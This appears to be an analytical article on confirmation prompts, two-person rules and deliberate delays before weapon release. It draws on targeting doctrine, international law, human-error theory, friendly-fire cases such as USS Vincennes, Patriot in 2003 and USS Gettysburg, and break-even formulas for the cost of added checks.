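# Confirmation steps, two-person rules and deliberate delay before weapon release

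## The steps between choosing a target and releasing a weapon

Armed forces go through a series of steps between choosing a target and releasing a weapon at it. A soldier under fire goes through them mentally in about a second, while bombing a building may take weeks of work by people who never meet. Release is the act that commits a weapon to a target, whether a launch, drop or shot. The release authority is the person or post entitled to permit it.

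Most of the steps gather information or settle a legal question, and slow the process only as a side effect. Others deliberately make release slower or more effortful, so that someone has a chance to notice an error while the release can still be stopped. These obstacles, known as friction, include a prompt that asks the operator to confirm, a second person who has to agree, and an enforced wait. People disagree about whether friction improves judgment or only trains operators to confirm automatically. The effect depends heavily on where in the sequence the obstacle comes and what the person facing it can still find out.

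### One engagement, from detection to release

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the procedure NATO would follow for an air strike on a building it suspects is an ammunition store. Before anyone has seen the building, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, decides which sets of targets planners may consider, and the commander issues guidance within those limits.

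Detection comes next. For example, a drone's camera might pick up lorries coming and going at a building at night. Intelligence analysts then identify the building by establishing its location, appearance and purpose, and judge how much its loss would matter to the enemy. If the information is good enough, the building goes on a list of candidate targets. Other staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is, and whether its sources are reliable.

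The building then goes through a validation review, normally with a military lawyer's advice. The reviewers ask whether it is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would fit the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. The staff then formally nominate the building for attack and rank it against other targets. (Outside NATO documents, "nomination" can mean any target that a person or machine proposes for approval, and a software tool may produce one at the moment of detection.) Planners match a weapon to the building and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, since the law forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the commander approves, the building joins a prioritised list, which goes to the air component to carry out. Sensitive targets also need a decision at strategic or national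 level.

The last steps take minutes. The aircrew find the building and must obtain positive identification, confirming by eye or sensor that it is the target headquarters validated. They then arm the weapon, typically with a switch separate from the release button, and release it. If friendly troops are close by, a qualified controller must clear the attack first.

Sari's main point about this procedure is that targets are selected in stages, each of which narrows the pool of candidates, rather than in a single choice. A crew confirming a target in the cockpit is therefore checking only whether it is the building that was selected. They can catch a wrong aim point, and they may see something the analysts never saw, such as children in the yard. But they can hardly re-examine whether the lorries were carrying shells or flour.

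The steps above make up what doctrine calls deliberate targeting, in which staffs vet known targets over days and sometimes years. Dynamic targeting covers targets that nobody anticipated, known targets that the staff could not locate until now, and targets that they had identified but not selected in time. For these, staffs follow a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess) and apply the same criteria less formally and in far less time. They may not examine such targets in the same detail before the strike, according to US joint doctrine, which Sari cites.

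The final step before weapon release can be light for a planned target, because many people have already had the chance to object. When a target appears suddenly, fewer people have reviewed it, so the final step needs to be more thorough even though there is less time for it.

### Four kinds of friction

The simplest step is the confirmation prompt, a request to affirm an action just chosen. Usually the person who chose the action also answers the prompt. This means the step requires few resources, but it also limits the protection, because someone who mistakenly believes that a building is an ammunition store will readily confirm that belief.

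A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part before an action can go ahead. They may sit side by side or on different continents. The rule makes it harder for one person to act alone, and it may bring a second opinion, but only if the second person has information to base one on.

A minimum dwell forces someone to view a target or hold a release for at least a set time. This allows time for a second look or a late report, but a lorry may drive away or an incoming missile may arrive during the delay.

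A system can also require the operator to record why the release is justified before the control unlocks, for instance which evidence shows that the building has a military use. This step requires more of the operator than the others, and it leaves a record that investigators can examine afterwards. Designers can combine any of these steps. For example, a second person might have to watch the video for twenty seconds and write a line of explanation before agreeing.

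### Consent, veto and the machine's proposal

Any of these obstacles can work by consent or by veto. Under a consent step, nothing is released until a person actively agrees. Under a veto step, the release goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. The two may have the same operator, screen and time limit, and differ only in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator looks away for half a minute or the data link drops, the weapon is released under a veto step but not under a consent step.

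Speed is the usual argument for giving an operator only a veto, meaning the option to override a weapon that otherwise proceeds on its own, or for giving the operator even less control. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships against missiles since 1980, carries out every step from search to kill assessment without operator input during the engagement. Sari notes that navies and armies have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. These weapons count as autonomous because, once activated, they select and engage targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an operator may watch and keep the option to override, but the weapon does not need that person in order to function.

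Decision-support systems detect, sort and recommend, but leave the decision to a person. Project Maven, a US programme, applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures. Israel's Habsora reportedly checks sources against each other, for example whether a suspect's telephone is at the expected address, before it flags a target for an analyst. Blanchard and Bruun argue that these systems differ in practice from autonomous weapons in how their errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies something can take lethal action immediately, while a decision aid's mistake hurts someone only if a person acts on it.

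Every strike that begins with a decision aid passes through at least one person, but how much that person adds is less certain. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can turn the person at the consent step into what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver".

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, goes further, arguing that even an attentive approver may be unable to judge whether a target is lawful. Her example is a civilian who takes part in fighting and loses legal protection only while doing so. To decide whether he is a lawful target now, someone has to know what he is doing and in what circumstances. A system that selects its own indicators from phone and sensor data and presents a finished target profile leaves out that context. Villar accepts that tools which only display information, and let the operator draw the conclusion, do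 not have this problem.

Her argument is conceptual, and she offers no measurements of how operators behave. It also does not apply to every tool, since Sari finds that some leave the human decision substantively open while others narrow it to confirmation. But it does expose a weakness in friction itself, because a twenty-second delay does not help an operator whose screen shows nothing to examine.

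### What Article 57 and the US directive require

The central legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. States commonly read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, so they must check less when a target appears suddenly than when staff have had a month to examine it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the duty to verify is also part of customary international law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

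The article suggests two design controls. The duty to verify calls for a check before release, and a consent step is a natural place for it. The duty to cancel calls for a way to stop an attack already under way, so a force that relies on consent alone, even where it is technically possible to call the weapon off, has addressed only the duty to verify.

Autonomous weapons complicate target verification. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the operator must complete verification before launching such a weapon. Sari thinks this is impossible. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and picking out the individual object, and he argues that the duty applies to the actual object under attack. An operator who sends a weapon to look for tanks in a valley has approved a category of target before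 anyone has picked out a particular tank. If Sari is right, consent at activation comes too early to satisfy the whole duty. The judgment about excessive civilian harm is also incomplete at that point, because it presupposes a verified target. States could respond in opposite ways, either by keeping a person in contact with the weapon until it finds something or by letting the machine finish the verification.

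US policy is based on Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's rules on autonomy in weapons, which require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The current version dates from January 2023, and there is no sign that the department had replaced it by the end of August 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write it into law and partly define it. The bill would require systems to allow human supervision, include a method of intervention or termination, have a fail-safe way to switch to manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also require the military to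 log failures and near misses.

Having a person supervise a weapon with the means to stop it amounts to a veto step. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not otherwise require the Pentagon to get a person's active agreement before each release.

### Where the international talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December working draft by the treaty's group of government experts, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it listed limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements a weapon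 may undertake on its own, and the ability to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner". It also called for states to provide interfaces that operators can understand and to act against automation bias.

Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text on 5 September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By then the key phrase had become "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey's delegate gave a more restrictive reading just before the experts adopted their report, stating that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government that reads the phrase this way can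 accept the text and still field weapons over which humans have no stronger control than a veto.

The convention's review conference then had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Before dawn on 21 November, the conference agreed to two more years of talks without deciding whether the result will be binding. Løvold (2026), who advocates a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by 3.30 in the morning the wording had changed from "negotiate" to "elaborate" and no longer included a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

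As far as public sources show, none of these rules and drafts requires a particular button, a second person's approval or a delay of a set length. An armed force can build a system that requires two people and a ten-second hold, or it can use a supervisor with an override and argue that this complies.

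## Naming the error that an added step should stop

None of these rules names a particular step, so whoever specifies a weapon's controls has to choose one that suits the error they expect. A hinged cover over a release button will prevent an accidental press, but not a deliberate release by a crew that has misidentified the target building.

### Slips, mistakes, violations and unauthorised acts

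The usual vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who sorted errors by what the person intended. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason first asks whether the person meant to act at all, then whether the action went as planned. If it did not, the person has made a slip (doing the wrong thing) or a lapse (forgetting to do the right one). If the action went as planned but failed to achieve its purpose, the plan was at fault, and Reason calls that a mistake.

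A pilot who means to zoom the camera but presses the release button has made a slip, and so has a planner who types 31 for 13 in a set of coordinates. A pilot who deliberately bombs a building because he thinks it holds shells, when it holds flour, has made a mistake. Slips mostly happen in routine work, when the person's mind is elsewhere, but people can make mistakes even when they are concentrating fully.

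Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. An analyst who knows that the rules require two sources but passes a target with only one has committed a violation, perhaps only to keep up with the queue. An unauthorised act is a release by someone who has no right to make it, such as a saboteur or an officer who decides on his own to start shooting. It also breaks a rule, but it needs separate treatment because the person wants an outcome that the force has not permitted and will work around a control that is merely inconvenient. The safety magazine SHP calls sabotage extremely rare in industry and concentrates on the other categories, but armed forces can't set it aside so easily.

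Misidentification is harder to classify. Reason lists some cases among the slips and lapses, because people sometimes see what they expect to see. For example, train drivers used to a green signal at a certain point have occasionally perceived a red one as green. But for someone designing a consent step, this error belongs with the mistakes, because the driver would confirm that the signal was green if prompted.

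### Matching the step to the error

Slips are the easiest errors to stop, because the person already knows the right action. A guard over a switch turns one movement into two, and a confirmation prompt gives a pilot who meant to zoom a moment to notice that he pressed the wrong control. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, distinguishes the wrong action on the right object from the right action on the wrong object. A prompt that reads "Release weapon?" catches only the first kind. An operator who has selected the wrong radar track does want to release a weapon, so the prompt has to show which track he is about to fire on.

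Prompts do little to prevent violations, because the person already knows the rule. A lock that stays shut until a second source is on file works better, as does a colleague willing to refuse. But a second signature does not help if the whole team takes the same shortcut.

A two-person rule can stop a rogue release even if the second person knows nothing about the target, as long as neither person can perform both parts of the release. Two people are less likely to go rogue together than one is alone.

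Only information can correct a mistaken belief about the target. That information might come from a different sensor, a flight timetable or a colleague who has watched the building by day. An added step helps only if it brings in such information or makes someone look at what is already on the screen.

### How USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the weapon release almost second by second, because the ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the button presses.

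The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, which airlines shared with the Iranian military. The cruiser's radar picked it up at once, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another operator then checked its transponder, the device that answers a radar signal with an identifying code. He left his equipment set on the area around the runway for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and he received a military code that probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used that code. Others soon repeated his mistake, calling the aircraft an F-14 over the control room's voice circuits, although the ship's main combat system only ever held a civilian code for it.

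Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, William Rogers, knew about the aircraft for roughly the last three minutes and forty seconds, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

Even so, the crew went through several checks and delays. They told the task force commander that they meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and he agreed on condition that they warn it first. He had no live data link, so he took their identification of the aircraft on trust. The inquiry counted nine radio warnings on two emergency frequencies, none of which the aircraft answered. At 20 miles Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions matching an F-14, and he waited more than a minute longer.

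The firing controls caused further delay. The U.S. Department of Defense's fuller release of the inquiry shows that the missile supervisor pressed a button about 23 times to request a guidance radar. The system blocked every request because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for his post, kept pressing "engage" or "assign" when the display prompted him to select a weapon. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05 GMT, and three seconds later the coordinator found the right button. The supervisor asked aloud for confirmation of the order, received it, and pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile left the ship at 06:54:22.

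Release therefore took three people, a key, a spoken check and a superior's agreement. These steps gave reasonable protection against a slip or a lone rogue operator. But the prompt that delayed release concerned the choice of weapon, and the spoken check concerned the order. No step in the firing sequence required anyone to recheck the aircraft's identity.

### Why nobody corrected the identification

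The ship's radar showed the aircraft climbing steadily, as an airliner would after take-off, yet at around 15 miles a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. The investigators could not fully explain this. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit, and also considered that he might have confused range with altitude. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the climb. The large screens that the senior officers watched could not display live altitude. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

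One officer did jump up and call out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, describes two more missed chances. A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, but he assumed that Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his assessment.

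Cox also reports that Rogers asked about the aircraft by an old track number, which by then belonged to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. That would be a wrong-object slip contributing to a mistake. The official investigators ruled out a track crossover on the data link, but their own timeline shows an operator briefly calling up the other aircraft, at 448 knots, so the point remains unsettled.

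The radio warnings were a weak test of identity, because an airline pilot who isn't listening and an attacker who ignores the call both stay silent. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the emergency channel. They praised Rogers's pause at 20 miles, but during the extra minute he received the false report of a descent, which suggests that delay may not help by itself.

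Senior officers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because even without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile". This should worry designers of confirmation steps. If the default is hostile, a check can prevent weapon release only by producing evidence that the target is harmless, and most of the checks that day could not have done so.

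According to Cox, Vincennes had also violated standing orders by entering Iranian waters, and the admiral who approved its gunfire at the boats did not know where the ship was.

The US Navy had a similar failure on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. The navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders realized what was about to happen too late to use it. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators called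 the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", whereas the 1988 inquiry had called Rogers's decision prudent.

### When a step pays for itself

A check strict enough to have saved Iran Air 655 might leave a ship undefended in another case. Rogers's crew had that danger in mind because Iraq had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before. A simple break-even test compares the two risks.

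Let *p* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that the step catches, and *f* the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful strike and *V* the cost of losing a valid engagement. The step pays when

*p* · *d* · *W* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *V*

The left side is the harm that the step prevents per nomination, and the right side is the military value that it loses. Dividing both sides by *p* · *d* · *V* shows that *W*/*V* has to exceed (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* · *d*).

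In an invented example, a headquarters reviews 200 nominations, of which 20 are wrong. The added step catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the valid ones. It therefore stops 12 wrongful strikes, lets 8 through, and loses 9 of the 180 valid engagements. Nine divided by 12 is 0.75, so the step is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than three-quarters as bad as a lost engagement. Most commanders would readily accept that. Changing one assumption at a time gives results less favorable to the step.

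| Assumption | Wrongful strikes stopped | Valid engagements lost | Step pays if a wrongful strike costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 12 | 9 | 0.75 lost engagements |
| Only 2 of the 200 are wrong | 1.2 | 9.9 | 8.25 lost engagements |
| The step catches only 10% of wrong ones | 2 | 9 | 4.5 lost engagements |
| The step rejects 5% of everything at random | 1 | 9 | 9 lost engagements |

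The last row describes a reviewer who can't tell good nominations from bad. There are nine valid targets for every wrong one, so his rejections help only if a wrongful strike is worse than nine lost engagements. If it is, the force would do better to cancel all 200 strikes.

The type of error affects *d*. Suppose that 5 of the 20 wrong nominations contain mistyped coordinates and 15 come from misreading the building. A prompt that reads the coordinates back might catch 4 of the 5 typing errors and none of the misreadings, which makes *d* 20%. If it still rejected 5% of valid nominations, the threshold would rise to 2.25. A prompt that simple would probably reject far fewer, and at 1% the threshold falls to 0.45. A weak step can be worth having if it rejects very few valid nominations, as long as nobody relies on it to catch the 15 misreadings.

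### What the formula leaves out

The test counts valid engagements that the step rejects, but not those the force loses because the target moves or fires during the wait. It also represents a second check with a single value of *d*, which doesn't show how often both checkers miss the same error.

Averages also hide large differences in consequences. A step that catches 12 empty sheds and misses a school has the same *d* as one that catches the school. Losing a valid engagement may mean bombing a depot tomorrow instead of today, or it may mean losing a ship. The values of *W* and *V* for a planned strike are therefore of little use in designing a step for air defence.

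A force also may not know *p*. Twenty-five minutes after the missiles hit, the crew of the Vincennes reported that they had shot down an F-14. If the target had been an anonymous lorry on a desert road, the report might never have been corrected, and the strike would have been counted as a success. Adding a step may also change *p* if analysts start forwarding doubtful nominations because they assume someone later will catch them.

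A more basic objection is that unlawful harm does not belong in the sum at all. On this view, no number of destroyed ammunition stores can make up for an unlawful attack on civilians. The law partly supports this view. Civilian harm may be weighed against military advantage only when the target is a military objective, and no advantage makes it lawful to target civilians. The duty to verify under Article 57 also does not depend on whether a check does more good than harm overall, although the military value of a lost engagement can affect what counts as feasible. Someone who holds this view could still use the formula to choose between steps that all meet the legal duty, or to argue for more checking than the law requires, but not to justify dropping a feasible check.

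## Working out how much delay the engagement can bear

The break-even test does not yet account for valid targets that a force loses during review. An ammunition store will probably be there next week, but a ship may have less than a minute to stop a missile. Anyone specifying an added step therefore needs to know how much time the engagement leaves for people and what the force loses with each extra second.

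### Building a time budget

The designer works out a time budget backwards from the latest moment the weapon can usefully reach its target. For a ship's crew, that is when the incoming missile gets so close that destroying it no longer protects the ship. For a pilot hunting a lorry, it is when the lorry drives off. Subtracting the weapon's flight time gives the latest useful moment of release. The designer then takes the time from detection to that release and subtracts the seconds the sensors need to establish a track and the network needs to carry reports and orders. The human decision and any added step have to fit in the time that remains.

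In an invented example, a ship detects a missile 25 km away, flying at 300 metres a second, and must destroy it at least 5 km out. The missile covers those 20 km in about 67 seconds. The radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track, reports and orders take 5, and the interceptor needs 7 to fly out, which leaves the crew about 45 seconds. A missile flying three times as fast covers the distance in about 22 seconds, which leaves the crew no time. The crew would have time for a ten-second hold against the first missile, but the same hold would make defence against the second impossible.

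The delay budget should assume the fastest threat the weapon has to stop and degraded communications. It should also separate the time available to the crew from the time available to the release authority. On USS Vincennes, seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire, but the captain knew about the aircraft for only about half that time.

### How long different engagements last

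*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives rough figures for the fastest systems. Active protection systems such as Trophy, which destroy rockets aimed at a vehicle, work in milliseconds. Systems that defend bases against rockets, artillery and mortar shells fire within seconds of radar detection. A few milliseconds is too short for a consent step, so a person can control a system like Trophy only beforehand, by deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at.

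For longer-range air defence, ARI says the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot operate on timelines of seconds, though supervisors can still intervene. Designers should treat such general figures cautiously. ARI says a Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detecting a British Tornado jet in 2003 and hitting it, but the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the crew had about one minute to decide. The British inquiry had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure deserves more weight. A confirmation step designed around ten seconds would have excluded checks that are possible in a minute.

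The time available to engage a drone depends largely on how far away it is when the radar first detects it. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 200 seconds to arrive from 10 km away, but only 20 seconds from 1 km. If ten arrive together, the crew has to divide that time between them.

On the ground, the limit depends more on what the enemy does, so a force has to estimate it from its own records. Suppose that enemy gunners usually drive away three minutes after firing. If radar takes 30 seconds to locate the gun and the return shells take 40 seconds to land, people have 110 seconds to approve counter-battery fire. A vehicle on a road has no predictable deadline, because it may turn into a garage at any moment. When troops are under attack, the target may stay where it is, but the troops may take casualties while they wait for support. Fixed installations allow the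 most time, and staffs may vet them for days or even years.

### Adding the wait to the break-even test

For targets that may leave at any moment, a half-life is a convenient way to express the cost of waiting. If half of the targets escape every *h* minutes, half remain after *h* minutes and a quarter after 2*h*. A wait of *t* minutes therefore loses the share

*L* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The reviewer has already rejected a share *f* of the valid targets, so the wait can lose only the rest. The step now pays when

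*p* · *d* · *W* > (1 − *p*) · [*f* + (1 − *f*) · *L*] · *V*

In the earlier example, the step stopped 12 wrongful strikes and rejected 9 of the 180 valid targets, leaving 171. If *h* is ten minutes, a thirty-second wait loses 3.4% of those, or about 6 targets. The force then loses 15 valid engagements to stop 12 wrongful strikes, and the break-even cost ratio rises from 0.75 to about 1.2. If *h* is one minute, the wait loses 29%, or about 50 targets, and the ratio rises to about 4.9. The table gives the share lost and the break-even ratio for other waits.

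| Added wait | Half escape every minute | Half escape every 10 minutes | Half escape every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5.6% lost, ratio 1.55 | 0.6% lost, ratio 0.83 | 0.1% lost, ratio 0.76 |
| 30 seconds | 29% lost, ratio 4.92 | 3.4% lost, ratio 1.24 | 0.6% lost, ratio 0.83 |
| 5 minutes | 97% lost, ratio 14.55 | 29% lost, ratio 4.92 | 5.6% lost, ratio 1.55 |

A designer can also work out the longest acceptable wait from the losses a commander would accept. A commander who considers a wrongful strike twice as bad as a lost engagement can accept losing up to 24 valid engagements to the step. Rejections account for 9, which leaves 15 for the wait, or 8.8% of the 171. That allows a wait of about 8 seconds when *h* is one minute, 80 seconds when it is ten minutes and 8 minutes when it is an hour.

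These figures assume that the wrongly nominated targets stay put. If they leave at the same rate as the valid ones, the delay also prevents some strikes on wrong targets that the reviewer failed to catch, and the ratio falls from 4.9 to about 4.1. The formula also treats an escaped target as permanently lost, although the force may find it again later. Finally, *t* includes only the time by which the step postpones release, so a second reviewer who works while the aircraft is still flying to the target may add no delay.

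The half-life does not suit every engagement. Engaging an incoming missile keeps its full value until the deadline passes, then loses all of it. When troops are under fire, the designer has to add the casualties expected during the wait to the right-hand side.

### The military case for speed

Supporters of faster targeting think in terms of the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. ARI wants legal limits on autonomous weapons but also sets out the case for using them. The side that completes the loop faster has a structural advantage, because it can turn better information into better decisions before the enemy exploits the gap. Artificial intelligence shortens the first two stages by sorting more sensor data than any staff could read. The US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, has called for the Pentagon to adopt AI at "wartime speed".

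Supporters of autonomy also argue that an enemy will try to jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and that a weapon that needs consent for each release can't fire without that link. ARI considers this their strongest argument but also the most dangerous one, since nobody can recall the weapon if it picks the wrong target.

Patriot's record against real missiles in 2003 supports the case for speed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The panel criticised the system's largely automatic operation, but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require it.

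A missed interception can kill many people. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to stop an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 Americans in their barracks, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). In March 2026 an Iranian drone hit a base in Kuwait and killed six Americans, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). A software fault caused the failure at Dhahran, so it is not evidence that approval steps lead to deaths. But such losses show how large *V* can be in air defence, and why a commander might refuse even a short hold.

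As a compromise, ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for systems that shoot down incoming munitions. On the figures in the table, a five-second delay would have little effect on the engagement unless targets were escaping within a minute or so.

The choice of five seconds has weaker support. ARI takes its lower bound from studies of drivers resuming control of automated cars, who understood very little of the situation in under three seconds and gained little after seven. Those drivers had a simpler question to answer than someone judging whether a building is a lawful target. The upper bound comes from research in which ten-second delays in position updates made it harder to identify friendly forces. That research was about stale data, so it doesn't establish a limit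 on how long someone can usefully look at a live picture.

### Time pressure that comes from headquarters

Critics reply that the time pressure often comes from one's own side rather than the enemy. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. A nuclear missile that arrives within 30 minutes creates an inherent shortage. Commanders induce one when they expect staff to keep up with a machine's output.

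Their example of an induced shortage is Israel's bombing of Gaza, as anonymous sources described it to the magazines +972 and Local Call. One source said that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. Another said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. These are allegations from a few people, and Amoroso and colleagues have no independent measurements. Their distinction is still useful wherever a headquarters reviews targets in a queue.

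A headquarters that reviews 100 nominations a day for 20 seconds each spends about 33 minutes on them. Spending ten minutes on each would take just under 17 hours, which three people could cover in a working day. If the targets are buildings, the force could add staff to do this, and it would lose very few of the targets by waiting.

Commanders can object that some buildings matter only while a particular person is inside, and that a force opening a war wants to strike before the enemy disperses. The US-Israeli war on Iran began this way. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, cites some 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff may have spent weeks preparing many of them, so the average does not measure how long anyone looked at each target.

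The same war also shows that leaving available time unused can do harm. A US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, most of them students, and Marijan notes that later reporting attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. The school could not move, so there is little reason to think that a further check would have lost the target. But the extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to get newer information about the building.

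### Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Air-defence crews can more credibly say that they had no time, but their errors in Iraq in 2003 suggest that some had more time than they used.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew. Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the operators believed they were under attack. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The British investigators thought the jet's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning the crew.

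A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the operators had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. A better-disciplined crew might therefore have fired just as quickly.

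The exact sequence of events is less certain. Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at MIT, told The Register that the crew had fired immediately instead of using the available minute. He also inferred that the battery's data recorder was off, which would leave no reliable record of what the operators saw.

Better information would also have helped and, unlike delay, would not have left the crew exposed if the missile had been real. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators lacked the wider air picture. They had also not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have. Postol said the only such missile in the region was American.

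On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Defense Science Board, the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Jets and ballistic missiles fly very differently, so observing the target for longer might have exposed the error, but the board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It blamed excessive automation, poor IFF performance and weak links between air-defence systems, and recommended more operator control and safe return corridors for aircraft.

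The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. When so few objects in the sky are hostile, even a rare classification error can account for a large share of engagements. Counting only the nine missiles and the two jets, 18% of the objects Patriot crews fired at were friendly.

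In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot learned that a radar had targeted him and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. Waiting would have been dangerous if the radar had been Iraqi. Knowing where the friendly batteries were would have helped him without that risk.

### What USS Gettysburg's crew could have known

The Gettysburg fired at two Super Hornets within about a minute on the night of 21–22 December 2024, and the second missile missed by one or two aircraft lengths. According to *Five minutes of chaos*, the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. They had labelled the first two "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

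Much of the equipment that should have corrected them was unreliable. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF system had recurring faults that the sailors on watch did not know about. According to The War Zone, the cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

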